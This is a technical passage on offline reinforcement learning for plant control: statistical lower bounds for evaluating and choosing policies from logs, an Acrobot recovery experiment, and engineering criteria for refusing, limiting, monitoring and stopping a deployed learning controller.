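Better coverage is the most direct solution. If the operators had sometimes run the pump on fast with a nearly full tank, the two plants would have produced different logs. The number of examples needed depends on how predictable the outcome is. If the second plant floods only one time in five, there is still an 11% chance of seeing no flood in ten tries.

Known physics can do the same job without any new rows. A drawing of the pipework would show whether there is a spare tank.

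Assuming that performance changes smoothly can also rule out the bad case. If A and B are neighbouring exploration temperatures, and performance never changes by more than 10 points between neighbours, neither 40-point gap can occur. But a flood can make performance drop suddenly, so an engineer would need a reason to believe the assumption near the danger limits.

New data from a supervised test would separate the two plants too, provided someone can stop the test in time.

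The engineer can also keep the old controller without finding out which plant they have, because the log shows how well that controller performs. Suppose it earns 55 points over the same period. Keeping it gives up 45 points in the first plant, but the owners get about what they have now, as long as the plant does not change.

### Lower bounds for offline reinforcement learning

In the example, the two logs are identical. Theorists have also found cases where the logs differ slightly and enough data would settle the question, but the amount required is impractically large.

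Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied how much data is needed to estimate the return of a fixed policy. They assumed that a list of $d$ numbers, called features, describes each state and action, and that the true action values of every policy are weighted sums of those features. They also assumed that the log covers all $d$ directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. Under these favorable assumptions, a moderate amount of data is enough for accurate one-step predictions, but they proved that for tasks of $H$ steps, some systems need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples.

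Their proof also compares two systems. All logged rewards are zero until the last step, when the reward is either +1 or −1. In one system these rewards are equally likely, and in the other +1 is very slightly more likely. Each step also has one state that never appears in the log, and its value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times the value of taking a particular action in the logged states. The policy passes only through these missing states, so the slight bias grows at every step until the policy's return is 0 in one system and 1 in the other.

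With $d = 8$ and $H = 20$, the factor is 2 per step. An average reward of about one millionth in the log corresponds to a return of 1, and detecting it takes about a trillion samples. Such a log would easily pass Steier's leverage test because many rows share each direction, even though it contains none of the states that matter.

Density ratios would expose that gap, since the ratio for a missing state is infinite. But bounded ratios are not always enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved that even if the ratios are bounded and the learner uses a family of functions that includes the optimal values, the data required can grow with the number of states, which is enormous for a plant with hundreds of sensors.

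Logging with a good controller does not help in the worst case either. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies logs from a fixed controller chosen in advance. Its hard case resembles a combination lock, where only one sequence of actions leads to the reward. With three actions and ten steps, a random controller completes the sequence about once in 59,000 episodes. The paper proves that no other fixed controller does better on every lock of this kind. It also proves that the amount of data needed stays exponential even if the controller is already close to optimal and the aim is only to halve its remaining shortfall. If the goal is the best long-run average reward, as it might be for an industrial plant that never stops, no finite log is enough in the worst case.

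An agent that chooses its own actions does far better. It can open the same lock in at most 30 attempts by returning each time to the furthest point it has reached and trying a new action there. This is a strong argument for collecting new data, but only if a wrong action does nothing worse than waste an attempt.

*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) proved that, again in the worst case, choosing among even two or three fixed policies is no easier than estimating their returns. If a program could always choose the better of two policies, it could be used to estimate a policy's unknown return between 0 and 100. The program first compares the policy with an artificial alternative that always earns 50. If it picks the policy, the alternative's return rises to 75 for the next comparison; otherwise it falls to 25.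 Each choice halves the possible range, so seven choices determine the return to within a point. A program that chooses well from little data could therefore also estimate well from little data, which the earlier results rule out.

Liu and colleagues also found that choosing among policies can be difficult on logs that nobody had designed to be hard. They trained policies for the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest on half of a million-transition log and used the other half to choose among them. Neither fitted Q evaluation nor their own method consistently beat a random choice. The test covered only these two games, one learning algorithm and five random seeds. Fitted Q evaluation did choose well on small control tasks where they had made sure that the log covered every candidate policy.

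### How choosing a learner differs

These theorems concern estimating, finding or choosing a fixed policy, whereas Data2Online chooses a learner that collects new data after deployment. Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues cite the result by Wang, Foster and Kakade but, because of this difference, expect it not to apply to their own problem.

In Data2Online, Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues allow the candidate settings to include starting weights and any step size from 0 to 1. An agent with a step size of 0 never learns, so it is a fixed policy. If every candidate has a step size of 0 and different starting weights, Data2Online becomes the problem that Liu and colleagues proved hard. No engineer would deliberately choose such candidates, so we can conclude little from this case about agents that learn quickly. But because the case is allowed, any guarantee for Data2Online has to assume something about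 how well the candidates learn.

The two-plant argument doesn't depend on that reduction, because its scores already include whatever the agents learn after deployment. Recovery can help only by narrowing the gaps between those scores. If an agent with setting A caused one small flood in the second plant and then learned to avoid the action that led to it, it might earn 55 instead of 20. Choosing A by mistake would then lower the score by 5 points, and the engineer could reasonably take that risk.

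### A changed pendulum

The best evidence for recovery comes from the Acrobot experiment in which Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues doubled the length and mass of the first link after collecting the log. No log from the old pendulum could show how the new one would behave. An agent then learned from scratch on the new pendulum for 15,000 steps, using a hyperparameter setting chosen in the old calibration model.

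They compared it with three policies that could not learn after the change:

- one that an agent had learned during 50,000 steps on the original pendulum;
- the best policy that an agent had learned inside the calibration model;
- one from fitted Q-iteration on the log.

Across 30 logs, the learning agent beat even the first policy, which came from more than three times as much real experience, all of it on the old pendulum.

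So a setting can remain useful after a policy has gone out of date. It is harder to say how much of the advantage came from choosing a good setting, because the comparison did not include a learner with a randomly chosen setting on the changed pendulum. It also did not include an agent that started with the old policy and kept learning, which many engineers would try.

Recovery is also easy in Acrobot, where a poor attempt only takes longer, and Cartpole restarts after each failure. None of these experiments therefore included a mistake that the agent could not undo.

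### When recovery comes too late

In the earlier pump example, each minute within limits earns 1 point and an overflow loses 1,000. If a reckless setting causes three more overflows than a careful one while learning, but afterwards earns 0.05 points more per minute, it then needs 60,000 minutes, or about six weeks, to make up the difference. If the engineer judges settings over the first three weeks, the reckless one will still be behind.

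Later improvements in performance cannot offset some kinds of damage. An agent that ruins a water treatment plant's filter membrane may have learned what to avoid, but it no longer has a working plant where it can apply what it learned. Likewise, no later saving in electricity makes up for sending contaminated water to customers.

Recovery also depends on the agent receiving feedback about its failures. If contamination shows up only in a laboratory test the next day, and nobody includes the result in the reward, the agent will keep repeating the mistake.

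### When to refuse

Steier proposes a series of checks before and during deployment. If the coverage tests fail, the engineer abstains and collects more data. If they pass, the engineer estimates a range for the new policy's return and deploys it only if the whole range lies above the old controller's return. After deployment, the engineer tracks an upper limit on how far the policy falls short of the best possible one, and stops if that limit exceeds a tolerance.

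Comparing with the old controller is the most useful part for Data2Online, because it makes refusal a normal outcome. The rest is harder to apply, because the range describes a fixed policy and Steier acknowledges that such guarantees are largely absent for neural networks trained in the usual way. An engineer therefore also needs cruder checks. The checks proposed below follow from the two-plant argument and the earlier pump examples, but they have not been tested as a protocol.

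Setting A scores 45 points higher than the old controller in the plant where the unlogged action is harmless, and 35 points lower in the plant where it is harmful.

The engineer should deploy it only if the action is at least 44% likely to be harmless. If a flood would lower the score to −1,000 instead of 20, the required probability rises to 96%. The engineer may be able to justify that much confidence by consulting operators and pipework drawings, but not from the log.

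Refusing makes sense in any of these cases:

- A failure that the log does not contain would be irreversible, and nobody can supply a rule or a safe test for it.
- The simulator still cannot fail at the danger limits after repairs.
- Pessimistic and optimistic defaults favour different settings, and the wrong choice would cost more than the owners can accept.
- The old controller could not take over in time.

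### A limited first trial

If none of these applies, the agent can start with control over part of the plant's range. The limit depends on how fast the tank can fill. With ordinary demand, the fast pump raises the tank level by two percentage points a minute, so if an operator needs five minutes to take over, the agent has to give up control at 90%. If demand stops altogether, the level rises by four points a minute, and the agent has to give up control at 80%.

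The old controller's good record also applies only to situations it has handled, and a new agent may hand over the plant in a different one. In the pump log, the old controller spent 1,650 minutes with the tank between 70% and 90% full, but only 150 above 90%, which is another reason to hand over at 80%. The operators should practise the handover before the trial starts.

Each takeover should count as a failure and carry a penalty in the agent's reward. Otherwise the agent may learn that letting the tank fill up has no bad consequences, because someone always steps in.

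A week of 200-minute runs gives about 50 runs. If none needs a takeover, the earlier calculation puts the upper limit on the chance of a takeover at about 6% per run, assuming that the runs are independent and equally risky. Runs may not be equally risky when the agent is learning, because its policy in the second week may differ from the one tested in the first. The engineer should therefore widen the agent's range in small steps and keep the takeover limit in place while the agent is still exploring.

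### Comparing real failures with simulated ones

Before the trial, the engineer should run the chosen setting in the calibration model with the same takeover limit and record how often, when and why takeovers happen. Suppose the model predicts an average of two takeovers on the first day, but the plant has seven. If the model were right and takeovers were independent, seven or more would happen on only about one day in 200.

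One failure of a kind that never occurred in simulation is enough to show a problem. If the tank runs dry even once and no simulated tank ever did, the model's ranking ignored a danger that the agent faces. Failures that stop after a day in the model but continue all week at the plant also suggest that the agent is not learning as the simulation predicted.

The engineer can also detect problems before a failure by measuring how far each new state and action is from the closest row in the log. If 5% of the agent's real steps exceed the model's distance threshold but only 0.5% of its simulated steps do, the agent is leaving the region covered by the log ten times as often as it did in the simulation used to score it.

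### Going back and updating the log

Before the trial begins, the engineer should write down the conditions for stopping it, such as one failure of a new kind or more than five takeovers in a day. When any of these conditions is met, the old controller takes over and the agent stops learning on the plant. The same agent should not be restarted the next day, because that would only repeat the experiment.

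Going back to the old controller is safe only if it still suits the plant, which may have changed, as the pendulum did. The engineer should therefore judge it by its recent performance rather than its average over the whole log, and check it again if the pump or the membrane has been replaced.

The engineer then adds the trial's rows to the log, with a label showing whether the agent, the old controller or an operator was in charge. After rebuilding the calibration model, the engineer can replay the chosen setting in it and check whether the trial's failures appear. If they do, the engineer can run all the candidates again, but otherwise there is no reason to trust the rebuilt model's ranking.

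The new rows mostly record what one setting did within one range. They may show that running the pump on fast is harmless at 80%, but two plants that differ only above 90% would still have produced the same log. A setting that would take the agent above 90% needs its own test, or a physical rule, before anyone runs it.
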